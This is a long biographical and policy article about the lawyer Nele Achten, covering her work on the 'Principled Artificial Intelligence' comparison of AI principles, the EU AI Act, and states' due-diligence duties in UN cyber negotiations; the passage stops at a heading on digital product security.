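# Nele Achten: Work on AI Principles, International Cyber Law and the Security of Digital Products

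## Education, research posts and the public record

Nele Achten is a German-qualified lawyer who has worked on international law, cybersecurity policy and technology governance at Harvard University, the University of Exeter and ETH Zurich, a Swiss federal university. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), on which she is the second of five authors, compares 36 sets of AI principles, in which governments, companies and other groups state the values that should guide how people build and use AI. Most of her other documented research concerns cybersecurity. Her public work addresses three questions: what AI principles have in common, what states owe each other in cyberspace, and how governments can make digital products (software, hardware or both) more secure.

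The facts of Achten's career come mainly from short biographies, several of them undated, that institutions posted while she was working with them or about to speak there. The biographies agree on most points, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the text is shared. One sentence about her research interests appears almost word for word in ICT4Peace's *Nele Achten*, an undated profile from a Swiss foundation, and in Harvard Law School Program on International Law and Armed Conflict's *Researcher and Practitioner Series with Nele Achten* (2021), the announcement of a talk. Both probably come from a single text, which she may well have supplied.

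### Legal training and teaching

German law graduates complete a practical traineeship before they can qualify for the bar. Achten did hers with the German government and, according to ICT4Peace, worked during it at institutions including Eurojust (the European office through which national authorities cooperate on criminal cases), the German embassy in Colombia, and Amnesty International in Berlin. She then qualified to practise in Germany as a *Rechtsanwältin*, or attorney.

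She also holds an LL.M., a postgraduate law degree, from the Geneva Academy of International Humanitarian Law and Human Rights. International humanitarian law is the law of armed conflict, and states were disputing how far it applies in cyberspace when Achten reported on United Nations talks in 2019. The biographies give no dates for the degree, the traineeship or the bar qualification, so their order is unclear.

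Before her doctorate, she taught constitutional and migration law to law enforcement officers. Another undated profile, the University of Exeter's *Nele Achten*, also lists work as a research assistant in the same period. Neither profile names the employer or mentions computers or networks in its account of these early years. Her first posts with a clear link to cybersecurity were at Exeter and Harvard.

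### Exeter and Harvard

Achten became a doctoral candidate in law at Exeter, attached to the Exeter Centre for International Law. She researched the duty of states to prevent and stop harmful cyber operations. The start date is missing here too, but she was a candidate by September 2019, when the online publication Lawfare identified her as one.

Achten's time at Harvard overlapped with her doctorate. According to the Harvard Law School Program on International Law and Armed Conflict, she was an affiliate and visiting researcher at several Harvard institutions from 2018 to 2020. Other biographies list the Law School, the Kennedy School and the Berkman Klein Center.

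Sources differ on the date of the Law School visit. According to the University of Exeter, Achten was a visiting researcher at the Law School in the spring term of 2019. The author note to Achten's article *New U.N. Debate on Cybersecurity in the Context of International Security*, published by Lawfare on 30 September 2019, dates the visit to "last year", which on a plain reading means 2018. The span of 2018–2020 includes both dates, so it does not settle the matter.

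The same author note lists Achten as affiliated with the Cybersecurity Project at Harvard Kennedy School. The school credits its former deans Joseph Nye and Graham Allison with launching a project on cybersecurity at its Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs, which studies cyber and other digital questions as part of security policy. The note doesn't give Achten a title at the project or mention any work she did for it.

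Her link to the Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society is better documented. The centre, also at Harvard, brings together scholars, technologists, lawyers and advocates to study the internet and its effects. In June 2019 the Berkman Klein Center (2019) named Achten among 22 new affiliates for the 2019–2020 academic year. The centre said its fellows would work mainly in Cambridge, Massachusetts, while affiliates would take part from institutions around the world. Achten could therefore have held the role while studying for a doctorate in England, and it does not by itself show that Harvard employed her or that she lived nearby.

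A year later, the Berkman Klein Center listed her as a returning affiliate for 2020–2021. The centre held the first term of that year remotely because of the pandemic. She was still an affiliate in April 2021, according to the biography for her Harvard talk.

As a Berkman Klein affiliate, Achten founded and led a working group on "cybersecurity: law, tech and policy". The only source for this is the ICT4Peace profile, which probably dates from between mid-2019 and early 2021, since it lists Achten as an affiliate and doesn't mention Zurich. The group would have started no earlier than 2019. Its members, output and duration are unknown, and the April 2021 biography doesn't mention it.

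### Work for the Cyberlaw Clinic, Access Now and ICT4Peace

Achten also worked for three organisations during the Harvard years. One was Harvard Law School's Cyberlaw Clinic, where Achten was a research assistant. The clinic dates from 1999 and is based at the Berkman Klein Center, according to the centre's *technology law* page. Like other law school clinics, it gives students practical experience with real legal problems. It provides free legal services on the internet and emerging technologies, according to USENIX's profile of one of its lawyers, *Kendra Albert, Clinical Fellow, Harvard Law School*.

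Her documented work on AI governance also came through the clinic. The University of Exeter says she took part with the clinic in a mapping of AI principles, which matches the subject of *Principled Artificial Intelligence*. Her biographies otherwise describe her as a researcher in international law and cybersecurity, and none lists AI as a main field. This suggests that the white paper was a project she joined at Harvard rather than the centre of her research.

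Achten was a consultant for Access Now, an international human rights organisation that works on digital rights. Her role at ICT4Peace, a foundation that works on information technology and international security, is less clear. The Harvard Law School Program on International Law and Armed Conflict says she was a "consultant and research assistant" for the clinic, Access Now and ICT4Peace, but does not specify which title applied to which organisation. ICT4Peace's profile of her does not describe her work for the foundation.

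During this period ICT4Peace was sending comments to the Open-Ended Working Group, the UN cybersecurity forum open to all member states and the subject of Achten's Lawfare article. The foundation's collection of those comments, *ICT4Peace and the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on International Cybersecurity* (Meyer and Stauffacher, 2021), lists Paul Meyer as author and Daniel Stauffacher as editor. Its title page does not name Achten, and there is no good basis for attributing any of the foundation's positions to her.

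The Exeter profile mentions recent research on the regulation of online speech in Germany but gives no title, publisher or finding, so her views on the subject remain undocumented. The biographies also name no publication from her time with Access Now or ICT4Peace. Consultants often write internal memos or contribute to texts that appear under an organisation's name, so she may still have written for either one.

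### The Sino-European working group

According to the University of Exeter, Achten took part in a Sino-European working group in 2019 on how international law applies in cyberspace. The description fits a group that first met in Beijing on 29 and 30 April 2019, convened by the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, the European Union Institute for Security Studies and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP).

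GCSP's *Sino-European Expert Working Group on the Application of International Law in Cyberspace* (2019) describes a meeting of 25 legal experts. They compared Chinese and European understandings of key legal terms, discussed which existing rules apply to cyber operations, and worked through cases involving critical infrastructure and disruptions to the functions that keep a society running. The group was partly meant to contribute to the official EU-China Cyber Task Force and a semi-official dialogue that ran alongside it, and could take up specific legal questions between the meetings of those two.

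The GCSP's account does not name the 25 experts. Achten was probably one of them, since she took part in 2019 and the organisers planned the second meeting for 2020, but no attendance list confirms it. The group kept meeting after her last documented involvement. EU Cyber Direct's *Sino-European Expert Working Group on the Application of International Law in Cyberspace* (2025) reports a fifth annual meeting in Suzhou in October 2025.

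This gave her a chance to hear the disagreement at first hand while she was writing a thesis on what states must do about cyber operations. The Swiss foreign ministry was one of three sponsors on the European side, along with the European Union and the Dutch foreign ministry. Two years later, the Swiss ministry commissioned her longest sole-authored work on record.

### The Center for Security Studies in Zurich

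By April 2021 Achten had joined the Center for Security Studies (CSS) at ETH Zurich as a senior researcher. Her biography places her time at Harvard, from 2018 to 2020, before the move, so she probably started in 2020 or early 2021. CSS does research and teaching on national and international security, and cybersecurity is an established subject there. The World Economic Forum's profile of Myriam Dunn Cavelty, the centre's deputy head for research and teaching, lists cyberwar and the protection of critical infrastructure among her subjects.

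In April 2021 she was senior researcher for "cyber security and foreign policy", and in November for "cybersecurity policy". She had the longer title again in December, so the difference is not evidence that she changed jobs. She was also the CSS contact point for the Geneva Dialogue on Responsible Behaviour in Cyberspace, a forum the Swiss government started to discuss the duties of companies and others in cybersecurity.

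The ministry commissioned *Governance Approaches to the Security of Digital Products* (Achten, 2021) for this forum. It compares how different governments regulate product security. In the acknowledgments, Achten thanks her CSS colleague Jakob Bund for discussions and feedback. Bund led the centre's work on cyberdefence from 2020 to 2022, according to *Jakob Bund*, a profile by the German foreign policy institute SWP.

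She stayed in contact with Harvard after taking the Zurich post. The talk advertised for 21 April 2021 was part of a series in which visiting professors and fellows affiliated with the Law School present current work to students. The organisers restricted it to current Law School students and planned no recording. The announcement gives no topic, but the biography printed with it is the fullest dated account of her career.

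### After December 2021

The last dated event in this record is a session on 9 December 2021 at the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting on internet policy held that year in Katowice, Poland, and online. Digital Watch's *Security of digital products* (2021) identifies Achten as a senior researcher at CSS and summarises her presentation of the product security research.

These sources do not document her occupation after that date or whether she completed her doctorate, which she was still working towards in April 2021. She may have finished the thesis later, or moved to a post without a public profile, but the sources do not support either conclusion.

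Old profiles can mislead because they stay online in the present tense. Lawfare's undated contributor page, *Nele Achten*, still describes her as a doctoral candidate and Berkman Klein affiliate who was at Harvard Law School "last year", the same wording as in the September 2019 author note. A reader who hasn't seen that article would misdate the visit by several years and might mistake a 2019 student affiliation for her present position.

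## What 36 sets of AI principles have in common

In early 2018 Jessica Fjeld, later the lead author of *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, was collecting AI principles "in a clutter of open browser tabs and printouts". New sets seemed to appear every other day. She recognised some recurring vocabulary but could not tell how similar the documents were or which were outliers. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles* (2020), she recalls feeling the need for "some kind of yardstick".

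Fjeld was assistant director of the Cyberlaw Clinic, where Achten worked as a research assistant, and the comparison became a clinic project. Hilligoss (2019) explained in *Introducing the Principled Artificial Intelligence Project* that the team wanted to know whether the principles were wildly divergent or similar enough to suggest that norms were emerging across the sector. The team also wanted to know whether starting from ethics or from human rights law affected the content. It released a draft chart of 32 documents in June 2019 and planned a white paper for that summer. The paper came out in January 2020 and covered 36 documents.

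The findings are best read as the joint work of all five authors (Fjeld, Achten, Hannah Hilligoss, Adam Nagy and Madhulika Srikumar), because no source records how they divided the labour. The four names after Fjeld's are in alphabetical order, so Achten's place as second author is not evidence of a larger contribution.

### How the team compared the documents

For *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, Fjeld, Achten and colleagues (2020) chose 36 documents they considered prominent, aiming for a mix of places and types of organisation rather than a complete collection. Governments issued 13 of the documents, the private sector eight and civil society groups five. The other ten came from bodies such as intergovernmental organisations and coalitions with several kinds of member.

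Ryan Budish, an assistant research director at the Berkman Klein Center, sat on an OECD expert group on AI governance, according to the Center's *Virtual Event*, the announcement of a talk. The principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, are among the 36. Budish was not one of the five authors, and there is no sign that his OECD role affected the coding.

The team recorded up to 80 data points for each document, including its issuer, date, intended audience, geographical scope and principles. They grouped similar principles and ended up with 47 under eight themes. The chart published with the paper shows how often each theme appears and in which documents, and lists the principles under each theme.

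A document counts towards a theme if it contains at least one of the theme's principles, so some of the percentages overstate how much the documents agree. Accountability, for example, includes auditing, impact assessments, appeals against automated decisions, legal liability and environmental responsibility. Two documents could both count towards its 97% without sharing any of these principles.

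Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared 84 documents, and Rudschies, Schneider and Simon (2021), in *Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate*, compared 40. Each team drew up its own categories, so the matches in this table are approximate.

| Theme | Fjeld and colleagues, 36 documents | Rudschies and colleagues, 40 documents | Jobin and colleagues, 84 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
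| Fairness and non-discrimination | 100% | 82.5% | 81% (justice and fairness) |
| Privacy | 97% | 87.5% | 56% |
| Accountability | 97% | 75% | 71% (responsibility, including accountability) |
| Transparency and explainability | 94% | 95% for transparency, 77.5% for explainability | 87% |
| Safety and security | 81% | 75% | 71% (avoiding harm) |
| Professional responsibility | 78% | 77.5% (responsibility) | no separate category |
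| Human control of technology | 69% | 70% | no separate category |
| Promotion of human values | 69% | 62.5% | 49% (doing good) |

### One theme in detail: safety and security

Four principles make up the safety and security theme: safety, security, security by design and predictability. Safety means that a system works properly and avoids unintended harm. Security means that it can withstand outside threats, and security by design means building in protection from the start. A system is predictable if its inputs produce the outputs its makers expect.

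Google's 2018 principles and the 2017 Asilomar principles both fall under this theme. Google promised to build and test its systems for safety, and to apply strong safety and security practices to avoid unintended results that create risks of harm. The Asilomar principles come from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies. They call for AI systems to be safe and secure throughout their operational lifetime, and verifiably so where feasible.

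These commitments are rather different. Google was describing its own engineering practice, and a company could keep that promise and still release a system that turned out to be unsafe. The Asilomar wording sets a standard for the system itself and requires proof that the system meets it, with a generous exception. The tally counts each document once under the same theme.

### References to human rights

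Fjeld and colleagues found that 23 of the 36 documents (64%) referred to human rights, but only five used international human rights as their overall framework. VentureBeat's *AI Weekly* highlighted this part of the paper, reporting that seven of the eight private-sector documents referred to human rights, compared with four of five from civil society and six of 13 from governments. The newsletter took the private-sector figure as an encouraging sign that companies were looking beyond profit, at least on paper. That seems generous, since a company can refer to human rights with little effort.

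The overall figure also changed a good deal between versions. Hilligoss reported in June 2019 that just under half of the 32 documents in the draft referred to human rights, which means 15 at most. Adding four documents could have raised the total to no more than 19, but the published total is 23, so the team must have replaced some documents or changed what they counted as a reference. Either change would be acceptable in a draft, but the figure is sensitive to such choices.

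Rudschies and colleagues found almost the same overall share, 62.5%, but the opposite pattern between public and private issuers. Human and citizen rights appeared in 11 of 14 documents from public bodies and in only five of 12 from private ones. The difference may come partly from how the two teams grouped issuers and partly from what they counted as a mention. The groups are too small for either result to be good evidence that companies in general take human rights more or less seriously than governments do.

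### How much consensus is there?

Fjeld and colleagues describe a growing consensus around the eight themes, which they call a "normative core". This could mean that organisations use the same words, mean the same things by them, are similarly committed to the principles, or change their behaviour because of them. Each claim is stronger than the one before it and has weaker evidence.

Jobin and colleagues searched more systematically than the Harvard team and still found much of the same language. They began with four web pages that collected links to guidelines, then ran six Google searches and screened the results up to the 200th listing. They then followed citations and kept adding new documents until 23 April 2019. Two researchers sorted the ethical content into eleven principles. None of these appears in all 84 documents, but five appear in more than half: transparency, justice and fairness,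 non-maleficence (avoiding harm), responsibility, and privacy.

The percentages for the 84 documents are mostly lower than the Harvard ones, especially for privacy. The choice of documents probably explains much of this. The 84 include a House of Lords report and a study of malicious uses of AI, neither of which is a set of principles in the usual sense, while Fjeld and colleagues picked well-known sets of principles. The 97% figure is therefore not a sound estimate for AI guidelines in general.

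Fjeld and colleagues also noticed that documents covering all eight themes tended to be more recent. They took this to suggest that the conversation was starting to converge, "at least among the communities responsible for the development of these documents". Imitation could produce the same trend, since anyone drafting principles in 2019 had dozens of earlier lists to borrow from and could add another heading with little effort.

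The qualification about communities also matters because the United States and the United Kingdom together account for more than a third of the documents in the larger sample. No African or South American country is represented except through international organisations. Jobin and colleagues worried that richer countries were shaping the debate in ways that neglected local knowledge and cultural pluralism. Their search may have added to the imbalance, since they could include documents in only five European languages.

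#### The same words, with different meanings

Jobin and colleagues found that the documents share a vocabulary but differ on what the principles mean, why they matter, who and what they apply to, and how to put them into practice. Transparency is the most common principle in their sample, but the documents differ on whether developers should disclose source code, the use of data, a system's limitations, investments in AI or other information. Data protection offices and nonprofits mainly propose audits, while the private sector proposes most of the technical solutions. A company and a regulator could both support transparency but disagree about whether an outsider may inspect the system.

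The documents also assign responsibility to different parties, whether developers, designers, institutions or industry, and there is disagreement about whether an AI system could be accountable in the way a person is. Some principles conflict in practice. For example, reducing bias may require larger and more diverse datasets, which is hard to reconcile with giving individuals more control over their data.

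The groupings are open to dispute. AI Ethics Lab's own map of AI principles places transparency and accountability under justice, while the Harvard team has a separate theme for each. The Lab also lists explicability under more than one heading. Neither grouping is wrong, but the number of themes on which everyone agrees depends partly on how the principles are grouped.

None of this contradicts the paper, which examines the 47 component principles because interpretations varied within the themes. The finding that organisations chose similar headings is sound, but it doesn't show that they would settle a particular dispute in the same way.

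#### Differences between companies, governments and experts

Rudschies and colleagues looked directly at who supports what. They read guidelines from 2016 to 2019, with 14 from public bodies, 14 from expert groups and 12 from private organisations, and recorded 49 principles. Their overall results overlapped heavily with the Harvard ones. Once they separated the issuers, though, the private documents stood out:

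| Principle | Public | Expert | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | 71.4% | 64.3% | 0% |
| Democracy and rule of law | 71.4% | 42.9% | 8.3% |
| Sustainability | 57.1% | 35.7% | 16.7% |
| Explainability | 92.9% | 85.7% | 50% |
| Accountability | 78.6% | 85.7% | 58.3% |
| Privacy | 85.7% | 92.9% | 83.3% |

Freedom, for example, appears in 47.5% of the 40 documents, just short of a majority. Without the private documents, the figure would be 68%. Whether freedom counts as "common ground" therefore depends on how many company documents a researcher includes, which has nothing to do with how much freedom matters.

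Rudschies and colleagues also observed that companies favoured principles for which technical fixes or laws already existed, such as privacy, security and non-discrimination. They suggested self-interest as a reason, since new principles could bring new constraints. This is plausible but hard to establish from the documents alone. A company may leave out democracy because it considers it a matter for governments. Five of the 12 private-sector documents also did refer to human rights, which include freedom.

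Fjeld and colleagues had allowed for this criticism. They suggested that others map the views of particular stakeholder groups, as Rudschies and colleagues then did. Fjeld and colleagues also explained that sustainability was not a theme because, although they recognised AI's effect on the environment, they did not find enough related content in the documents. They were reporting what organisations had written, so leaving a topic out of their eight themes was not a judgement of its importance. The criticism applies more strongly to anyone who uses the themes as a checklist of what ethical AI requires.

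#### Do principles change what developers do?

All three comparisons analyse text, so none can show that a principle changed a product. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) gives reasons to doubt that principles would change products on their own. He notes that lists of AI principles had come to resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics, but argues that the resemblance is misleading because medicine has supports that AI development lacks.

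Doctors share a broad aim, the health and well-being of the patient, and owe their patients fiduciary duties, which require them to put the patient's interests first. AI developers have no comparable common aim. Mittelstadt adds that they lack a long professional history with settled norms, proven methods for turning principles into practice, and strong legal and professional accountability. Software engineers who ignore their company's AI principles usually don't face anything like the professional bodies that can end a doctor's career for ignoring medical ethics.

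Fjeld and colleagues largely agree. They call principles "a starting place for governance, not an end" and write that a set of principles on its own is unlikely to be more than "gently persuasive". They think its effect depends on the policies, laws, professional practices and everyday routines around it. Fjeld put the point more sharply in an article for the business magazine *Fast Company*, excerpted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Google and Microsoft shouldn’t decide how technology is regulated* (2020). She compared relying too heavily on big technology companies to asking a fox about henhouse security, and called on policymakers to set out real-world measures soon.

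Mittelstadt warns against celebrating a consensus that may hide deep political and normative conflict, while Fjeld and colleagues see the common themes as something to build on. Both could be right, because a legislature can take a heading from a widely shared list and then argue over its content. Lawmakers, at least, have to reach a decision.

### From principles to binding law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 turned several of the themes into legal duties, mainly for "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. Recital 27, in the Act's explanatory preamble, refers to the 2019 ethics guidelines of the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which are among the 36 documents in the Harvard comparison.

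Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Where appropriate and proportionate, these people must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure. This is much more specific than a general commitment to keep humans in control, and an inspector could check whether the procedure exists and works.

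Safety and security reappear in Article 15, which requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must protect them against outsiders who try to alter their behaviour, including by tampering with training data. Article 10 addresses fairness by requiring providers to examine their data for possible biases, and Article 13 addresses transparency by requiring them to give the organisations using a system enough information to interpret its output.

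Companies that breach their duties as providers of high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. These fines provide some of the legal accountability that Mittelstadt found missing. The Act does less to address the shortage of proven methods, because it leaves much of the technical detail to standards, and words such as "appropriate" still need interpretation. The rules also take effect in stages, with bans on certain uses of AI in force since February 2025. Most high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them.

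The EU's General Data Protection Regulation had applied since May 2018, before many of the 36 documents appeared, so some of the organisations that promised to respect privacy were promising to obey existing law. Sustainability, which did not qualify as a theme in the Harvard comparison, has made less progress towards binding law, and Article 95 of the AI Act mostly leaves it to voluntary codes of conduct.

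## What states must do to prevent cyber harm

Achten's doctoral research examined what states must do to protect against, prevent and stop cyber operations, and the line between voluntary commitments and binding law. According to the University of Exeter, she was looking for gaps in existing international law and developing a framework to keep global networks safe. ICT4Peace adds that she studied how responsibilities divide between states and private businesses. According to a fuller Exeter profile, her doctorate dates from 2018, after her LL.M. in 2013–2014 and the German bar exam in 2014–2016.

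In a less conventional part of the project, Achten asked whether recognising information technologies as a "common good" could improve protection against cyber threats. The profile doesn't define the term or give her answer. States usually owe the duty to prevent cyber harm to one another, so a state can complain when it is harmed. Treating networks as a common good might support a duty to protect the network itself, for instance by cleaning up infected computers before anyone uses them against a particular victim, but it is less clear who could enforce that duty. In the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021), experts from 25 states call the peaceful use of these technologies "vital to the common good" but give the phrase no legal status.

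### Due diligence, attribution and cyber norms

Due diligence is a state's duty to take reasonable steps to stop others from using its territory to harm other states. A state meets this duty if it makes a proper attempt, even if the attempt fails. If it does nothing, it may breach the duty even though it had no part in the harm.

The idea is much older than computers. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after British warships struck mines in the Corfu Channel, because Albania had not warned them. Kastelic (2021) notes in *Due diligence in cyberspace*, a paper for the UN's disarmament research institute UNIDIR, that the current UN wording on cyberspace closely resembles that judgment.

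Attribution is the separate question of who carried out an operation and whether the law treats it as a state's own act. A state is responsible if its intelligence service attacks another country, but if criminals attack from its territory without its direction, it can at most be responsible for failing to act.

A cyber norm is a voluntary expectation of how states should behave. In 2015 a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), a UN group of selected states, agreed on eleven. Under norm 13(c), states should not knowingly let anyone use their territory for internationally wrongful acts through information technology. Ignoring a norm is not in itself illegal. Other states can respond with criticism or with unfriendly but lawful steps, such as expelling diplomats. If a state breaches a binding duty, the injured state can demand reparation and take countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise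 be illegal.

### An attack on hospitals

Suppose a criminal group rents servers in state A and uses them to disable hospitals in state B, and there is no evidence that A's government directs the group. The attack is then not A's own act. The United Nations report states that an incident coming from a state's territory does not by itself make that state responsible.

Much then depends on what A knew. If B sends A the server addresses and evidence of the attack, A has actual knowledge. It should acknowledge the message, which does not commit it to agreeing with B, and help establish what happened. Without a message from B, the case is harder because states disagree on whether it is enough that A should have known. Kastelic suggests considering A's capacity to detect the attack, whether detection was technically feasible, and A's past record of monitoring its networks. If A regularly spots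 similar attacks on its own hospitals, its claim that it didn't know is less convincing. But the experts also agreed that nobody expects a state to monitor all activity on its territory, so one missed signal would not be enough.

A must also do what it reasonably can. A well-equipped state could order the hosting company to disconnect the servers and preserve the data for the police. A state without a cyber response team might manage only to warn B and ask other governments or companies for help. Either way, A depends on a private business, since the duty falls on A but the company controls the servers. A therefore needs domestic law that allows it to give the order, and it is better to have this before an attack. (The companies that made the hospitals' software may have duties of their own.)

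Several states would limit due diligence to operations with serious consequences. An operation that disabled hospitals would very probably qualify, because patients could be injured and the experts use health care as an example of critical infrastructure. Norm 13(h) covers this case more directly. Under it, states should respond to appropriate requests to mitigate malicious activity that comes from their territory and targets another state's critical infrastructure.

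Read literally, norm 13(c) would not cover criminals acting alone, because only a state can commit an "internationally wrongful act". The 2021 report extends the norm to non-state actors but keeps the original wording. Kastelic would return to the language of the Corfu case and refer to acts contrary to the rights of other states, whoever commits them.

If A received B's warning and did nothing, although it could have disconnected the servers within hours, it has failed to meet the norm as the 2021 report explains it. Whether it has also broken the law is disputed.

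### Is the duty binding?

Kastelic collected the positions that states had published by 2021. He deliberately leaves open whether the duty is binding, but his survey shows how many separate disagreements there are:

| Question | Narrower view | Wider view |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a binding duty in cyberspace? | Not established: New Zealand, United Kingdom | Yes: Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Chile, Peru and others |
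| What must the state know? | Actual knowledge: New Zealand | What it should have known: Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Romania, Switzerland |
| When must it act? | Once there is an operation to stop: Australia, Ecuador | Beforehand too, to prevent one: Chile |
| How serious must the harm be? | Serious consequences: Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway | Any violation of another state's rights, on the wording of norm 13(c) |

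A state's view of the duty to prevent cyber harm can be broad in some respects and narrow in others. The Netherlands, for example, accepts that the duty is binding and would consider what a state should have known, but only where the harm is serious enough.

The case for a binding duty starts from states' agreement that existing international law applies in cyberspace. The duty in the Corfu case did not depend on the technology involved. The standard is also flexible, since a poor state with few specialists has to do less than a rich one. Due diligence also gives a victim some recourse when attribution fails. According to UNIDIR's meeting summary, *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, states complained at the UN in July 2026 about governments using proxies so that they could plausibly deny involvement. Under a binding duty, B would have to show that A knew and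 failed to act, but would not have to prove who gave the orders.

The main argument against such a legal duty is that customary international law depends on what states do and accept as law. The United Kingdom has argued that by calling this a non-binding norm, states show that there is not yet enough practice to establish a specific rule for cyberspace. The non-binding label does not rule out a legal duty, because the 2021 report describes norms and existing law as sitting "alongside each other", so a voluntary norm can cover the same ground as a legal duty. The lack of practice is a stronger objection, because Kastelic's court cases and arbitrations concern things like mines, warships and fumes from a smelter, and applying them to servers is still an argument by analogy.

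A binding duty could also make conflict more likely, even if both governments act in good faith. Kastelic imagines an attack that passes through government-owned equipment in a state where it did not originate. The victim notifies that state, which does nothing because it thinks only the state of origin has to act. The victim believes the duty is binding and takes countermeasures. The other state believes it has breached no duty, so it treats the countermeasures as illegal and retaliates.

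Transit is a difficult case anyway. The 2007 attack on Estonia, which flooded its systems with traffic, used infected computers in 178 countries. Many of those governments could not have known that the traffic was malicious, and blocking one country's share would have made little difference. The argument for a legal duty is strongest in the hospital case, which is much closer to the Corfu Channel case because A knows of a danger to life, can do something about it with modest effort and stays silent.

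Prevention, one of the three actions Achten asks about, has less support in the agreed texts. Kastelic notes that due diligence traditionally includes it, but he reads the 2021 report as rejecting a preventive duty because it refers to ending "ongoing activity". That may go a little too far, since the same report says a state should not permit others to use its territory for wrongful acts. Still, the specific steps it describes begin once a state is aware of a problem. A preventive duty would cost more, and it could also threaten privacy if governments met it by monitoring more of the traffic on their networks.

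### The UN debate in September 2019

Achten's only documented commentary on the UN negotiations is her September 2019 Lawfare article on the first substantive session of the Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG). The article mentions due diligence only in the author note. Achten dates the session to 11–12 September, while Digital Watch's *Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG)*, which draws on rapporteurs who followed the meetings, gives 9–13 September. She may have meant only the days on international law and norms, the subject of her article, but she doesn't say so.

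The UN had two groups because states had disagreed about the format. The GGE process began in 2004 and had failed to produce a consensus report in 2017. In 2018 Russia and others proposed the OEWG, which would include all member states. Australia, France, Germany, the United Kingdom, the United States and others wanted another GGE, with experts from 25 states. The General Assembly created both. Achten noted that most countries voted for both groups, although people had often described them as mutually exclusive, and that several opponents of the OEWG came to its first session.

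The sharpest dispute she reported was over international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. China wanted more study of which laws apply. Its representative said it was impossible to tell civilian from military objects in cyberspace. The representative also adapted Ronald Reagan's line on nuclear war, saying that "cyberwar cannot be won and must never be fought". The United States, Australia and Norway disagreed. The American representative argued that agreeing on the law would remind states to comply and would not invite conflict. The Australian representative agreed that states should not fight cyberwars but wanted the law as a "plan B" in case prevention failed.

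China's point about civilian objects is not a good reason to set the law aside. Humanitarian law already requires attackers to distinguish civilian from military targets, so if they can't do this in cyberspace, the natural conclusion is that many attacks would be illegal. A more serious worry is that legal rules might make cyberwar seem normal, and Egypt was also uneasy about giving the subject too much attention. Neither side's position would settle the hospital case, because it was a peacetime crime, which humanitarian law does not cover.

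States also disagreed about a new treaty. Iran, Russia and Syria wanted a binding agreement. Russia compared it to the law of the sea, where states accept that general international law applies but also have a specific treaty. Most representatives preferred to work on existing rules. Australia feared that a treaty would cover only a few cherry-picked areas and lower overall protection. The United States said that negotiations could take years and that norms might become binding over time.

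Achten did not say which side was right in either dispute. She wrote that states would have to identify concrete measures and assess their common interest, not just their national interests, if they wanted to do more than repeat that international law applies. She found it "refreshing" to hear from states outside the GGE and thought they might help soften old disagreements. Her advice is fairly general, though it fits her interest in a "common good" in her doctoral research.

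### From the 2021 reports to a permanent forum

Achten ended by asking how the two groups would complement each other and whether the OEWG would consider non-state actors, emerging technologies and the technical work of regional bodies.

The groups proved compatible, with the OEWG adopting a consensus report in March 2021 and the GGE following in May. In *International law*, a chapter for UNIDIR, Gronke and Steinbrecher (2026) find the GGE report more detailed but give the OEWG report particular weight because all member states agreed to it. The GGE's text on due diligence also addressed non-state actors, as the hospital case requires. The GGE noted that humanitarian law applies only in armed conflict and called for further study of how and when its principles apply. China, the United States, Australia and Norway were all members of the GGE, and each could see part of its own position in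 that wording.

A second OEWG ran from 2021 to 2025. The number of states taking part in its international law discussion rose from 44 at the first session to 73 at the eleventh and last. Twelve states published national positions for the first time, adding to the 23 that already had them. But states still could not agree on what due diligence requires or whether it is binding. Achten had repeated Egypt's hope that an OEWG report would at least record the disagreements and explain why they exist. The final report records that states expressed diverse views on due diligence, sovereignty, state responsibility and humanitarian law, but it hardly explains why they disagree.

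In July 2025 the OEWG agreed on a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism, with a week of plenary meetings and a week of thematic groups each year. Syria had suggested in 2019 that a treaty could set up a permanent body, but states created this one without a treaty. Pavlova and Painter (2025), in *The UN’s Permanent Process on Cybersecurity Faces an Uphill Battle*, warn that the Global Mechanism still decides by consensus, so the disputes that stalled the OEWG could stall it too. A single state can also object to a company's or nonprofit's accreditation, which is odd given how much of the infrastructure private companies run. Microsoft applied for all eleven sessions of the second OEWG and is among the organisations that states blocked or restricted.

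Pavlova and Painter also doubt that a treaty would improve compliance, since states that break political commitments break treaties too. The same doubt applies to a binding duty of due diligence. But even if making the duty binding did not change how states behave, it would affect what a victim could lawfully do when a state ignored a warning.

The Global Mechanism held its organisational session in March 2026 and its first substantive plenary from 20 to 24 July. NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) reports that Russia again pressed for binding agreements. Achten's question about emerging technologies now has a clear answer. According to UNIDIR, states discussed quantum computing and the use of AI to find vulnerabilities and speed up attacks. One thematic group covers emerging threats to critical infrastructure, and the other covers the capacities that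 states need to protect it. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists their first meetings for 7–11 December 2026.

There is no thematic group on international law. The United States opposed one, and Pavlova and Painter suggest this was partly because it expected Russia to use the group to promote a treaty. States have made more progress on practical measures. The second OEWG set up a global directory of government contacts for cyber incidents, so if state B's hospitals go offline, it should have a better idea of whom to call in state A. States have still not agreed whether A would be legally obliged to act on the call.

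## How governments can make digital products more secure

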